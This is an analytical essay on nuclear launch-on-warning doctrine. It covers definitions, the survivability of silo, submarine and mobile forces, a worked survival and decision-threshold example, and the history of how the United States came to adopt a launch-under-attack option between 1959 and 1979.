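# Launch on Warning as a Response to Weakening Second-Strike Forces

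## What launch on warning is

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an incoming attack and before its first warheads explode. The practice dates from the age of the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries nuclear warheads from one continent to another in about half an hour. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after lift-off, and radars detect the missile later in its flight. A leader therefore learns of the attack in time to act. The leader can fire at once, so that the enemy's warheads fall on empty launchers, or ride out the attack, which means absorbing it, finding out what happened, and then deciding how to answer with the weapons that remain.

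A country that rides out an attack may lose many of its missiles, and perhaps the leaders and communications needed to fire the rest. Firing at once avoids those losses, but nobody can call a ballistic missile back, and the sensors may be wrong. Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, nuclear-security researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* that an American president would have at most 20 minutes to decide whether to launch if the incoming missiles came from Russian soil, and might have no time if they came from submarines near the American coast.

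A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has come under attack. Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system, rather than its cities. Damage limitation, the usual aim of counterforce, means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, whether by destroying them, disrupting their command or intercepting them in flight.

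Damage limitation is part of American policy. The US Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) restated the need for counterforce capabilities to reduce an adversary's ability to use nuclear weapons. An adversary who takes that aim seriously has a reason to fire early. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that if Russia or China believed American warheads were heading for its missiles, it would want to launch those missiles before the warheads arrived. The association campaigns for arms reductions and wants Washington to drop the counterforce requirement, but American planners reasoned in much the same way about their own missiles during the Cold War.

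### From pre-emption to delayed retaliation

A state can fire at several points, which differ mainly in how much its leader knows by then. The earliest is pre-emption, which means striking first because the enemy seems about to strike. It relies on strategic warning, which is intelligence that an attack is coming, such as the dispersal of enemy forces. The enemy has not yet launched any missiles and might still decide not to. In launch on warning, the state fires after tactical warning, the detection of an attack already on its way. In launch under attack, as American officials more strictly define the term, the state waits a few more minutes for other sensors to confirm the first report. In delayed retaliation, the state rides out the attack and fires after explosions have confirmed that it was real.

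At each step along this line, the leader becomes more certain that an attack is real but risks losing weapons. If the warning is true, the step from pre-emption to launch on warning seems the largest, because only the pre-emptor intends to start the war. But a launch in response to a false alarm is an unprovoked first strike for the country it hits, regardless of what the leader who ordered it believed.

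### "On warning" and "under attack"

During the Cold War, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified government documents. Both terms meant launching after an attack was detected but before the first warhead arrived, even though "launch under attack" suggests that something has already landed.

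Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and well-informed critic of the practice, told the Archive that the newer term, launch under attack, had a specific meaning in one setting. Some senior commanders had pre-delegated authority, meaning permission given in advance to fire under stated conditions. Their instructions required them to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used the term for this delayed response.

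Outside that setting, the term has covered launches prompted by anything from a second sensor's confirmation of an attack to nuclear explosions. The Archive's editors apply it to a case in a 1958 State Department memorandum in which bombs were already falling on British and American territory. In 1975, analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, proposed launching on an "attack assessment" more authoritative than a satellite report. They left open whether the president would also need confirmed reports of explosions on American soil.

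Montoya and Kemp think "launch on warning" is the better description of current American practice because, they argue, only a detonation can show whether incoming missiles carry armed nuclear warheads. The United States requires dual phenomenology, meaning that two physically different kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radar, must both register the attack. Agreement between them is good evidence that missiles are flying, but it cannot show whether their warheads are nuclear and armed.

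Adam Lowther and Derek Williams, who defended the American arrangement in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, did not contest this point and treat the two terms as interchangeable. They objected that Montoya and Kemp had called launch under attack a "posture" and a "doctrine", when the United States has only an option. Montoya and Kemp seem to be right about the name. A second sensor is worth having because it makes a mistake less likely, but the order to fire is still given on evidence that missiles are in flight. The argument about the word "option" is harder to settle.

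### Ability, option and reliance

People who argue about launch on warning often misunderstand each other because the phrase can refer to the ability to launch on warning, the option of doing so, or dependence on doing so.

The ability to launch on warning depends on equipment and training. Defence24's *Launch on warning*, an article on China, reports a 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders that lists three requirements: sensors that can detect and track incoming missiles, forces ready to launch within minutes, and a chain of command that can reach a decision in time. A state that meets all three can launch on warning even if it has never planned to.

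A launch-on-warning option is a prepared plan, with targets chosen and orders written, that a leader may choose or reject. The United States was able to launch on warning for some years before it added the option to its nuclear war plan in October 1979. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, supporters of the present arrangement point out that no rule requires the president to fire when sensors indicate an attack.

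A state relies on launch on warning if its retaliation would fail without it, either because too few weapons would survive an attack or because no one would be left to order their use. American governments have denied relying on it for decades. Ronald Reagan's 1981 nuclear directive ruled out relying on an irrevocable launch on warning. The Department of Defense wrote in 2024 that the United States keeps the capability but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response."

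The option to launch on warning can deter an attack even if a government denies relying on it and never intends to use it, because the attacker cannot be sure of that. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that the capability alone, without any doctrine, would make a Soviet attack on American silos risky and unattractive. Lowther and Williams make the same argument about Vladimir Putin, who cannot know whether his warheads would strike empty silos. Reagan made the ambiguity deliberate in his directive, which instructed planners to leave Moscow with "strong uncertainty" about the American response.

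Relying on launch on warning, however, is awkward to admit. It tells an enemy that the force could not survive an attack, and it tells the public that a president might have to start a nuclear war within minutes based on data from a warning system. The RAND analysts of 1975 wanted the United States to develop the ability for its deterrent value, but they advised against declaring the policy because they expected fierce opposition to it as dangerous. A 1978 Pentagon study also objected that, although a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

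The denial could still be true, and part of it can be checked by estimating how many weapons would survive an attack. Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silo missiles, with 10,000 runs for each size of attack. One warhead aimed at each silo left about 205 missiles intact. An attack with every ballistic missile Russia had deployed left about 102. They assumed that no Russian weapon failed or interfered with another, which exaggerates the damage, and they left out roughly 1,000 American warheads on submarine missiles. On these numbers, the United States does not need to launch early to retaliate.

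There are two reasons for caution. The simulated attacks used the forces Russia had while the New START treaty still capped them, but Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, noted that the treaty expired in February 2026 without an agreed successor. Lowther and Williams had already argued that a Russian first strike would come only after a build-up beyond the treaty's limits. The simulations also count missiles, which can't be launched unless someone gives the order. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted to abolish launch on warning, but he evidently did not think surviving missiles were enough, because he also called for a "robust and enduring nuclear command system" to support retaliation after an attack.

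A force can also come close to relying on launch on warning through habit. Blair recalled practising it a hundred times as a young officer between 1972 and 1974, years before the option entered the war plan, and the force's whole command system operated on that timing. A president who decided to wait would be asking the force to do what it had rehearsed least. Retaliation might still succeed, but a government's statement of policy would not remove this problem.

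### Silos, submarines, mobile missiles and bombers

The pressure to fire early depends heavily on where a state keeps its weapons, and it is strongest for missiles in silos. A silo is a concrete shaft that protects its missile against anything short of a very close hit, but it cannot move, and an enemy with satellites knows where it is. Once enemy warheads become accurate enough, only a stronger silo, a defence that intercepts the warheads, or an early launch can save the missile. In a study for the American government in the 1970s, engineers at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, explained that an early launch was appealing because it would empty the silos before Soviet warheads arrived, so their accuracy would no longer matter.

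Silo missiles are also well suited to launch on warning. The United States has 450 silos, and the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* describes their missiles as the most promptly responsive part of the American force, because they are always ready and in direct contact with the country's leaders. The RAND team estimated in 1975 that the missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Planners valued this speed for attack as well as for survival. They assigned the missiles to targets they called time-urgent, such as bomber bases, missile sites and command centres, which they wanted to destroy as soon as possible after a warning. Early launch has therefore always served counterforce too, and planners who want to hit those targets quickly would still have a reason to launch early even if enough silos would survive an attack.

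In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran American official, feared that Soviet missiles would soon threaten American missile silos. He set out three choices for the United States: build a first-strike force of its own, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and "move entirely to sea". He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis but conceded that the country might be forced into it.

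Moving missiles to sea helps because an attacker cannot aim at a submarine it cannot find. As long as it stays hidden, a submarine on patrol can wait for hours or days while leaders establish what has happened. Lowther and Williams stress that submarines in port are easy targets, even for conventional cruise missiles, and that an enemy can stalk them as they leave harbour. They add that better sensors and computing may make the open ocean less safe. They wrote to defend the silos, so they have reason to dwell on these weaknesses, but they accept that submarines deep in their patrol areas are survivable today.

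Mobile missiles, which travel on heavy road vehicles, are also protected by the attacker's need to find them first, but they too are exposed at their bases. In their list of Russian targets, Montoya and Kemp represent the entire mobile force as seven bases, which is accurate only if the launchers have not dispersed.

Bombers ease the problem in another way, because they can take off on warning and turn back. When ICBMs were new, planners on Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council doubted that the United States would ever allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles based solely on a warning system. Reagan's directive made the same distinction two decades later, requiring the forces to be ready to launch recallable bombers on warning of a Soviet attack. This advantage is now largely theoretical for American bombers, which have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991. Crews would first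 have to bring weapons out of storage and load them.

A state with many submarines at sea can therefore doubt its sensors at much less risk than one that keeps most of its warheads in silos.

### Accidental war and unauthorised launch

Critics worry most about accidental war, which here means a nuclear war that begins when a leader deliberately launches in response to an attack that is not happening. Such a war could start without any malfunction or disobedience at the launch site, because the crews would be carrying out a valid order based on false information.

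An unauthorised launch is one that somebody carries out without a valid order. A commander who mistakenly fires within pre-delegated authority has authorisation, so that counts as accidental war. In principle, a missile might also launch itself. On 10 January 1984, the guidance computer of an American Minuteman III malfunctioned, and operators received a message that the missile was entering its launch sequence. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied there had been any real risk.

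The Department of Defense lists "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch" as separate things its safeguards should prevent, and they need different remedies. Codes, locks and reliable hardware guard against rogue crews and faulty computers. They don't stop a misinformed president from ordering a launch, and because that order would be valid, a dependable system would carry it out. Lowther and Williams cite 32 American nuclear-weapons accidents, none of which ended in an accidental detonation, but these are mostly evidence of how safe the weapons are, not of how reliable warning is. Warning systems have their own record of false alarms.

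### Where the three powers stand in 2026

The United States keeps the ability and the option to launch on warning but denies relying on it, and a Pentagon strategy review is considering giving damage limitation less weight. The public evidence on Russia is thinner, though the National Security Archive reads remarks Putin made in October 2018 as a strong sign that Russia plans to launch on warning. China is moving toward launch on warning, according to the American official Gebara (2026), who told Congress in April of a "policy shift toward a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture". But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe that China stores nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their launchers, and a missile without its warhead cannot be used to launch on warning. In November the leaders of all three countries promised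 a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

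## Why a threatened retaliatory force makes early launch attractive

A country can own many nuclear weapons and still be unable to retaliate with them. Wohlstetter's RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) lists six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force must clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to make a Russian attack folly, even if Russia had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber, even in a very strong shelter at its own base, would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale.

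Second-strike confidence is a state's belief that enough of its forces would survive a first strike, receive orders and reach their targets. A state loses it if it fears that an attack would destroy its missiles on the ground, that the order to fire would not get through, or that the few missiles left would not get past the enemy's defences.

These fears can persist even when the forces look adequate, because planners also worry about what a rival will have in ten years. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne (2017) used archives to study how American and Soviet officials judged the nuclear balance. She found that the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid 1960s, but neither government ever became convinced that it would last. Each kept looking for a way to escape its vulnerability, which gave the other reason to doubt its own forces.

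### How far early launch answers each fear

Launching early is the most direct way to avoid losing missiles on the ground, but an attacker can interfere with it. In 1968 the Strategic Air Command studied a "pin-down" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the American silo fields to keep the missiles from taking off. According to a command history published by the National Security Archive, the planners considered firing on warning the best military response, but politically unacceptable. It would work only if the crews received the order to fire before the submarine warheads arrived.

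The fear that orders will never arrive is mainly a fear of decapitation, an attack on the leaders or command system that would order retaliation. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, describes a president who must weigh the limits of early warning against the danger of losing control if the attack is real. Firing early lets the president use the command system while it still works, but only if the system is very fast. A 1981 Pentagon report assumed 3.5 minutes between the first Soviet submarine missile breaking the surface and the first attacks on American command and communications. It found no combination of equipment and procedure that could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. A state with so little time cannot rely on early launch to solve its command problem. It needs leaders and communications that can survive an attack, or it must pre-delegate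 authority to fire, which has its own dangers.

Early launch helps against missile defences by sending more warheads at them. How much it helps depends on the defence. A large salvo exhausts a limited stock of interceptors, which a small salvo may not do. Wohlstetter noted that designers had made the Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris small so that they would be easier to disperse or move, but that small missiles carry fewer decoys and jammers to help them past defences.

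### A worked example

Let p be the probability that a warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at. If an attacker aims n warheads at one silo and their chances of success are independent, the silo survives with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.8, a silo has a 20% chance of surviving one warhead, a 4% chance of surviving two and less than a 1% chance of surviving three.

A hypothetical state has 300 missiles in silos and 60 on road vehicles, each carrying one warhead. An attacker fires two warheads at every silo, each with a probability p = 0.8 of destroying it, and finds and destroys half the mobile missiles. The attacker's defences can stop 20 warheads. The state can ride out the attack, or fire early and get 90% of its silo missiles away before they are hit. For simplicity, the state does not fire its mobile missiles early.

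| | Ride-out | Early launch |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles that leave before the attack lands | 0 | 270 |
| Silo missiles that survive the attack | 12 | about 1 |
| Mobile missiles that survive the attack | 30 | 30 |
| Warheads that the defences stop | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads that arrive | 22 | about 281 |

Early launch delivers nearly 13 times as many warheads as riding out the attack. Some of this difference arises because the defences intercept 20 warheads in either case, which is almost half of the 42 fired after riding out but only about one in fifteen of those in the early salvo. If the defences stopped almost half of the early salvo too, early launch would deliver about 158 warheads, a little over seven times as many as riding out.

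The result also depends on F, the fraction of silo missiles that leave in time. In total, 22 + 288F warheads arrive. If a pin-down attack or a slow launch order held F to one half, the total would fall to 166. If no missile left in time, it would return to 22.

The formula probably overstates the attacker's effectiveness. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of American counterforce weapons, lists unreliable missiles, errors of accuracy and bias, and fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or disrupts another from the same side, among the obstacles to a counterforce attack. In the 1960s the US Air Force planned to assign an average of 1.67 Minutemen to each target to be sure that one reliable missile hit it, which implies that it expected only about 60% of them to work.

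Bias is a shared error, such as a mistake in the missiles' guidance that pushes every warhead off target in the same direction. A second warhead is then likely to miss whenever the first one does, which violates the assumption of independence. In the extreme case, both warheads always succeed or fail together, so the second destroys no additional missiles and 60 silo missiles survive in the example instead of 12.

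Montoya and Kemp's simulations in War on the Rocks show a similar gap. An attack with one warhead per silo left 205 missiles, which implies a kill probability, p, of about 0.49. At that value, the formula predicts that their largest attack, with three or four warheads per silo, would leave about 42 missiles, but they found that 102 would survive. This is probably because an attacker uses its best warheads first, so p falls as the attack grows. A planner who applies a single kill probability to every warhead will therefore tend to overstate both the threat from a large attack and the need to fire early.

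The attacker in the invented example also uses more warheads than it destroys, 600 against 288. If the target missiles carry several warheads each, an attacker can destroy more than it uses. In an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a critic of the American MX missile called its ten warheads a "self-induced vulnerability". The critic recalled Paul Nitze's charts from the late 1970s, in which the Soviet Union needed only two warheads to destroy a Minuteman carrying three. Putting many warheads on a few fixed missiles therefore increases both the enemy's gain from striking first and the owner's potential loss from waiting to launch.

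Early launch is only one way to deal with the vulnerability of land-based missiles. The Congressional Research Service (1981), which advises the US Congress, set out nine proposals, including launch on warning. Others included defending the missiles with interceptors, relying on bombers and submarines, and moving the missiles among many shelters so that an attacker would not know which ones were occupied.

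If the 300 silo missiles in the example were hidden among 3,000 shelters, the attacker could fire its 600 warheads at 600 different shelters. Each missile would have a one-in-five chance of being in a targeted shelter, where a warhead would destroy it four times out of five. On average, 252 missiles would survive. Such a system would be costly and difficult to hide, but the leader could wait instead of launching on warning.

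### The threshold for launching

Suppose a warning arrives and the leader judges that the attack is real with probability q, which depends on the sensors and on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Let C be the cost of launching on a false alarm, compared with holding fire. Let G be the gain from launching during a real attack, compared with riding it out. The average benefit of launching is qG − (1 − q)C, which is positive when

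q > C / (C + G).

If C and G are equal, the leader should launch when a real attack is more likely than not. If C is 99 times as large as G, the leader should be more than 99% sure that the attack is real before launching.

In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe develop a related test for responding to signs of an attack. Under this test, a state should act when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh both the rarity of attacks and the harm of acting wrongly. They estimate the harm of inaction from deaths in past wars. That would be the wrong measure of G for a missile launch, because the incoming warheads will kill people whether or not the state under attack launches early. G should include only the difference that early launch makes.

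When fewer warheads would survive an attack, G rises and the threshold falls. Suppose each extra warhead that arrives counts as one unit of gain and C is 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. With the invented force, early launch adds 259 warheads, so the threshold is 1,000/1,259, or about 79%. If the attacker instead has only one warhead for each silo and stronger silos reduce p to 0.5, riding out the attack delivers 160 warheads and early launch delivers 295. The gain falls to 135 and the threshold rises to about 88%. A leader who was 85% sure of an attack would launch early with the weaker force but not with the stronger one.

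The size of this effect depends on C. At C = 100,000, both thresholds are above 99.7%, so the state of the silos hardly matters. C should be very large, because a launch on a false alarm strikes a country that still has all its weapons and now has a reason to use them. If the leader counts foreign lives, C also includes the people killed by the launch itself. At a White House meeting in 1975, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, said that a Minuteman launch on warning could by itself cause 80 million Soviet casualties.

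The first few warheads matter most, so G should not count them all equally. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons of the accuracy he assumed might kill half the population of a city of 900,000 people without shelters. If the residents had shelters built to withstand 100 pounds per square inch, the same result would take about 60 weapons. On those figures, 22 warheads could kill half the population of four unprotected cities, but would be too few to do so in one protected city. If 22 are enough for whatever the state wants from retaliation, the other 259 add little to G. But if waiting would mean no retaliation at all, G could be much larger. Fear that launch orders will never arrive can therefore give a leader a stronger reason to fire early than the expected loss of most of the silos.

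Under the rule, a leader can only launch now or not at all. But a leader who can wait three minutes for a radar report and still launch the missiles should usually wait, even if q is already above the threshold.

### What retaliation gains after deterrence has failed

The retaliatory force exists mainly to deter an attack. Once a real attack is under way, deterrence has failed, so G has to come from what the retaliation itself would achieve.

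Retaliation might limit damage if it could destroy weapons that the enemy has held back. The physicist Richard Garwin doubted that it could. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), he said that a Soviet Union that had struck first would certainly have put its remaining missiles on launch under attack, and would fire them as soon as it detected incoming American missiles.

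The American launch option of 1979 had a related weakness. William Odom, of the White House national security staff, objected that it was aimed partly at "empty Soviet silos" and that using it could provoke a major Soviet response. A Pentagon targeting study had warned that ICBM strikes under existing American plans would kill so many people that they would probably provoke attacks on American cities. If the Soviet Union had attacked only missile silos, a large early reply might have led it to destroy American cities that it would otherwise have spared. G would then be negative, and the leader should not launch even when certain that the attack was real.

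Retaliation might also damage the attacker's army, industry or government, which could affect how the war ended. But most of these targets would still be there an hour later. Montoya and Kemp therefore argued that the United States would lose little by waiting. They counted 138 Russian nuclear targets and estimated that striking them would use 300 of the 400 American silo missiles, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, the weapons at those 138 targets would be gone, and about 102 American missiles would remain for the other targets.

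They also argued that launch under attack makes retaliation more likely only when the warning is false, since the United States would retaliate against a real attack in any case. This argument holds if a president or a successor can still give the order. But for someone who fears decapitation, waiting may mean that retaliation never happens. Similarly, a leader who values punishment for its own sake, or wants to show other states that aggression does not pay, can wait unless delay would make punishment impossible.

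The case for early launch is stronger before any attack begins. An enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack them, so the threat of early launch may save lives even though carrying it out would save none. But if all the value lies in the threat, G is zero when the warning arrives, and the threshold C/(C + G) equals one. A leader who followed the rule would not launch on any warning short of certainty, and would gain nothing by launching even then. An enemy who knew this would have no reason to fear an early launch.

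American officials dealt with this difficulty by leaving their intentions unclear. At the 1975 meeting, according to the National Security Archive, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft suggested that it did the United States no harm if Soviet leaders thought Washington irrational on this point. A government could make the threat more believable by having its missiles fire automatically when sensor readings met certain conditions, but a false alarm that met those conditions would then start the war. The value of the threat is therefore a reason to have the ability to launch early and to let the enemy know about it, but it gives a president who receives a warning no further reason to fire. Either the attack is real and the threat has already failed, or there is no attack to deter.

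### If submarines can retaliate alone

If the invented state had another 100 warheads on submarines that the attacker cannot find, it could ride out the attack and still deliver 122 warheads instead of 22. Early launch would deliver more, about 381, but its advantage would fall from a factor of nearly 13 to about three. If the submarine warheads that get past the defences are enough for retaliation, the silo missiles barely affect G.

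The critic interviewed by WGBH objected that Nitze's charts left out the American submarine missiles. One reply is that submarines may not stay safe. Another Congressional Research Service paper (December 1981) advised against depending mainly on them, because a Soviet breakthrough in submarine hunting or missile defence was "not expected but not impossible". It noted that an effective missile defence would weaken every ballistic missile, wherever it was launched from.

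This is a good argument for keeping several kinds of weapon, but a weaker one for firing the silo missiles on warning while the submarines are still safe. Montoya and Kemp say that the United States could bring back launch under attack if its submarines and silos both became vulnerable. That may be harder than they suggest, since crews and commanders would have to relearn a procedure that depends on speed. But a breakthrough in submarine hunting would probably not put a whole fleet at risk overnight.

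Communication is a more serious problem. Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that an enemy could jam long-distance signals to submarines and other mobile forces, or destroy the communication centres that sent them. Submarines leave time to repair the damage, provided someone with authority survives to order a launch. For a state with enough submarines at sea, the case for early launch therefore rests mostly on the fear of decapitation.

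Narang and Sagan (2022) argue in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that small arsenals and improving counterforce technology leave some nuclear states unsure that their forces would survive an attack. They suggest that China and North Korea may doubt their ability to retaliate against the United States, which has repeatedly refused to accept that it is vulnerable to them. They warn that such doubts could bring "use them or lose them" fears into every crisis.

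### Wohlstetter's warning about accidents

Wohlstetter wanted the United States to spend heavily on protecting its retaliatory force. He thought greater alertness, dispersal and mobility would make a deliberate Soviet attack less likely, but acknowledged that they would also increase the risk of unintended war, "to a smaller extent but still significantly". Higher readiness leaves less time to interpret an ambiguous signal, and dispersed weapons are harder to control.

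Wohlstetter used the example of bombers that take off on warning. Under the American "fail-safe" procedure, they turned back unless they received an order to continue, so if a radio failed during a false alarm, the crew went home. If the bombers were instead told to continue to their targets unless recalled, a single missed message could start a war. Wohlstetter wrote that with hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms, the probability of accidental war would rapidly approach certainty. Suppose 500 bombers took off and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the recall. The chance that at least one would miss it is about 39% for a single false alarm and about 92% over five.

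Since nobody can reliably recall a ballistic missile, Wohlstetter expected leaders to demand much clearer evidence before firing one, and he thought the decision would take longer and might never come. This is an early version of the threshold argument, since C is far higher for a missile than for a bomber that can turn around. But G is also higher when the missile is in a vulnerable silo, which pushes the leader to accept weaker evidence.

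*Meteors, Mischief, and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that accidents lead to war only through the decisions they trigger, so prevention has to include "constraining decisions". Wohlstetter thought a protected force would help with this. He wrote that if each side could destroy the other's forces by firing first, they would be like gunfighters in a western, for whom delay is extraordinarily risky. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how each side's fear of being struck first can increase the other's. If both sides could retaliate after an attack, each would have less reason to strike first and more freedom to guard against accidents.

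Wohlstetter's rule for choosing between protective measures was to reduce the chance of accident wherever this did not correspondingly increase vulnerability to surprise attack. Stronger silos and more durable communications fit this rule because they improve the chance of retaliation without requiring anyone to act on a doubtful warning. Launch on warning protects the missiles only if the leader is willing to act on such a warning.

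## How the United States adopted launch under attack

American officials argued for twenty years about whether a president should ever launch missiles on warning of an attack, and then wrote the option into the war plan. The National Security Archive has published many of their papers, which show two recurring motives for the option. Some officials feared that Soviet missiles would destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. Others wanted to hit certain Soviet targets within minutes of a warning, and would have wanted this even if the silos had been safe.

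### Fast missiles and strong silos, 1959 to 1968

On 3 June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on the president's science advisory committee, briefed Dwight Eisenhower on missile warning. Wiesner doubted the value of interceptors, but said that sensors able to detect Soviet missiles during launch would give the United States time to fire its own before they were destroyed. He and the other advisers were sceptical of MIDAS, the Air Force's planned infrared satellite, and preferred to carry the sensors on high-flying U-2 aircraft.

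General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, wanted a missile force that could survive an attack but was also "ready to react two to five minutes after warning." Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, asked why a force that could survive would need to react instantly. Anyone who wanted both must have had some reason for speed besides survival.

The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US nuclear war plan, included pre-emptive strikes when Eisenhower approved it in 1960, and the Air Force designed the Minuteman to launch within minutes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told John F. Kennedy that the first twenty Minutemen, once on normal alert, could leave their silos in thirty seconds. Zuckert later asked for 1,200 of them. Their main targets were 600 "time-urgent" Soviet sites, and he expected satellites to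 find more. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, limited the force to 1,000.

In 1961 McNamara assured Senator John Stennis that the fifteen minutes' notice expected from new radars would be enough to launch every bomber on alert, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas Ds. But when General Bernard Schriever cited launch on warning as a reason to build MIDAS, McNamara was "furious", according to a witness. He told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minutemen.

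The witness told this story years later, but it fits McNamara's refusal to deploy MIDAS in August 1962. He refused partly because of its cost and partly because stronger silos made early warning less important. He was treating protection as a substitute for early launch, as one would expect if he cared only about having enough missiles left to retaliate.

The Strategic Air Command returned to the idea in 1968, when it studied the pin-down attack by Soviet submarines. Its planners hoped that political objections to firing on warning would weaken as warning systems improved and the procedures for reaching a presidential decision became "streamlined". In the meantime, they listed what would have to change, including the missiles' reaction time, the safety rules and the crews' checklists. In this case, a new threat to the force clearly did prompt the request for early launch.

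### Satellites and Harold Brown's argument

In 1969 Senator Albert Gore Sr. and other opponents of anti-ballistic missiles suggested launch on warning as another way to save the Minuteman missiles. Richard Nixon's White House wanted to discredit the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible". To help, Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, pointed out that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. But he also noted that a new infrared satellite might produce only one false alarm a year, which weakened the argument considerably.

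That satellite, the Defense Support Program, became operational in the early 1970s. It could detect a Soviet launch nearly thirty minutes before the missiles arrived, about twice the warning that radar gave. In 1970, Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, thought the new sensors would mean the president no longer had to absorb an attack before retaliating with whatever survived. He suggested a controlled response of 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles against military targets away from cities. Perez said he was "not advocating" launch on warning, though he plainly saw its advantages.

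Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology and a delegate to the arms talks with Moscow, sent Henry Kissinger a more careful version. Brown wanted above all to limit missile defences. The obvious objection to this was that the Soviet Union might put several accurate warheads on its large SS-9 missile and destroy undefended American silos. Brown answered that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would deter such an attack, even without a doctrine.

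Brown conceded that launch on warning was not a "sure tactic", but he thought the United States could achieve the capability fairly easily by the mid-1970s. K. Wayne Smith, a colleague of Kissinger's, was unpersuaded because he thought the threat to launch on warning could encourage either side to act rashly in a crisis. Both could be right, since Brown's argument concerns a Soviet leader who is calmly weighing an attack, whereas Smith was worried about one who already thinks war is close.

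Officials disagreed about how soon the silos would be in danger. In 1971 the Defense Department, using worst-case assumptions, told a committee under Kissinger that the threat could arrive by the mid-1970s. The intelligence agencies expected it later. Some participants doubted that the silos' vulnerability mattered much while submarines could still threaten Soviet cities. Others asked how American leaders would behave in a crisis if they believed a large part of their force was vulnerable.

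The government still disowned launch on warning in public. In May 1970 Gerard Smith, by then the chief American arms negotiator, tried to reassure his Soviet counterparts by quoting Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's "hope" that no administration would ever adopt it. Within two years Bruce Blair and his fellow launch officers were rehearsing the practice. In the mid-1970s the Air Force proposed a demonstration in which a crew in California would launch a Minuteman in response to data from a warning satellite. A Pentagon supporter hoped the demonstration would ease concern about the missiles' "low survivability", but Deputy Secretary Robert Ellsworth cancelled it.

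### Into the war plan

Jimmy Carter made Brown his secretary of defence in 1977, and Brown's officials studied early launch again. The Pentagon study of 1978 found that the ability to launch under attack could deter Moscow by creating "great uncertainty", but that it was no alternative to modernising the missile force. If the president could not be reached, authority would have to pass within minutes to a successor who was safe, briefed and familiar with the warning system.

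Leon Sloss, a Pentagon official, directed a wider review, *Nuclear Targeting Policy*. His team wrote that launch under attack would not solve the missiles' vulnerability, that relying on it would raise the risk of accidental war, and that no one should force a president into a "use or lose choice" if other options existed. The team still recommended preparing an option for the silo missiles alone. The existing war plan gave those missiles no coherent set of targets of their own, and the team feared that using them as planned would bring retaliation against American cities.

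The new option was supposed to be less escalatory. Sloss's team wanted it to target military forces, arms production and command centres while limiting civilian deaths. They also wanted it to hit anti-submarine bases and launch sites for anti-satellite weapons, so that the remaining American forces would last longer. Brown's department accepted the idea as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and planned to have it ready in 1981 or 1982.

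On 1 October 1979, an option to launch only the Minuteman missiles under attack took effect in the war plan SIOP-5D. A week later, in the White House memorandum *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), William Odom, an army officer on the national security staff, urged his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have Defense Secretary Harold Brown withdraw the option.

Odom thought the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. He was more troubled by the high probability that the Soviet Union would attack and disable the sensors. Odom (1979) recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that five days earlier the Pentagon's command centre had put him on a 4 a.m. conference call about a submarine missile that only one radar had reported. He concluded that the president, if connected, would have had only uncertain data and a few minutes to use it.

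He also saw no rationale, except to ensure escalation, for targeting empty Soviet silos and some conventional military sites rather than the broad set of targets that Sloss's team had proposed.

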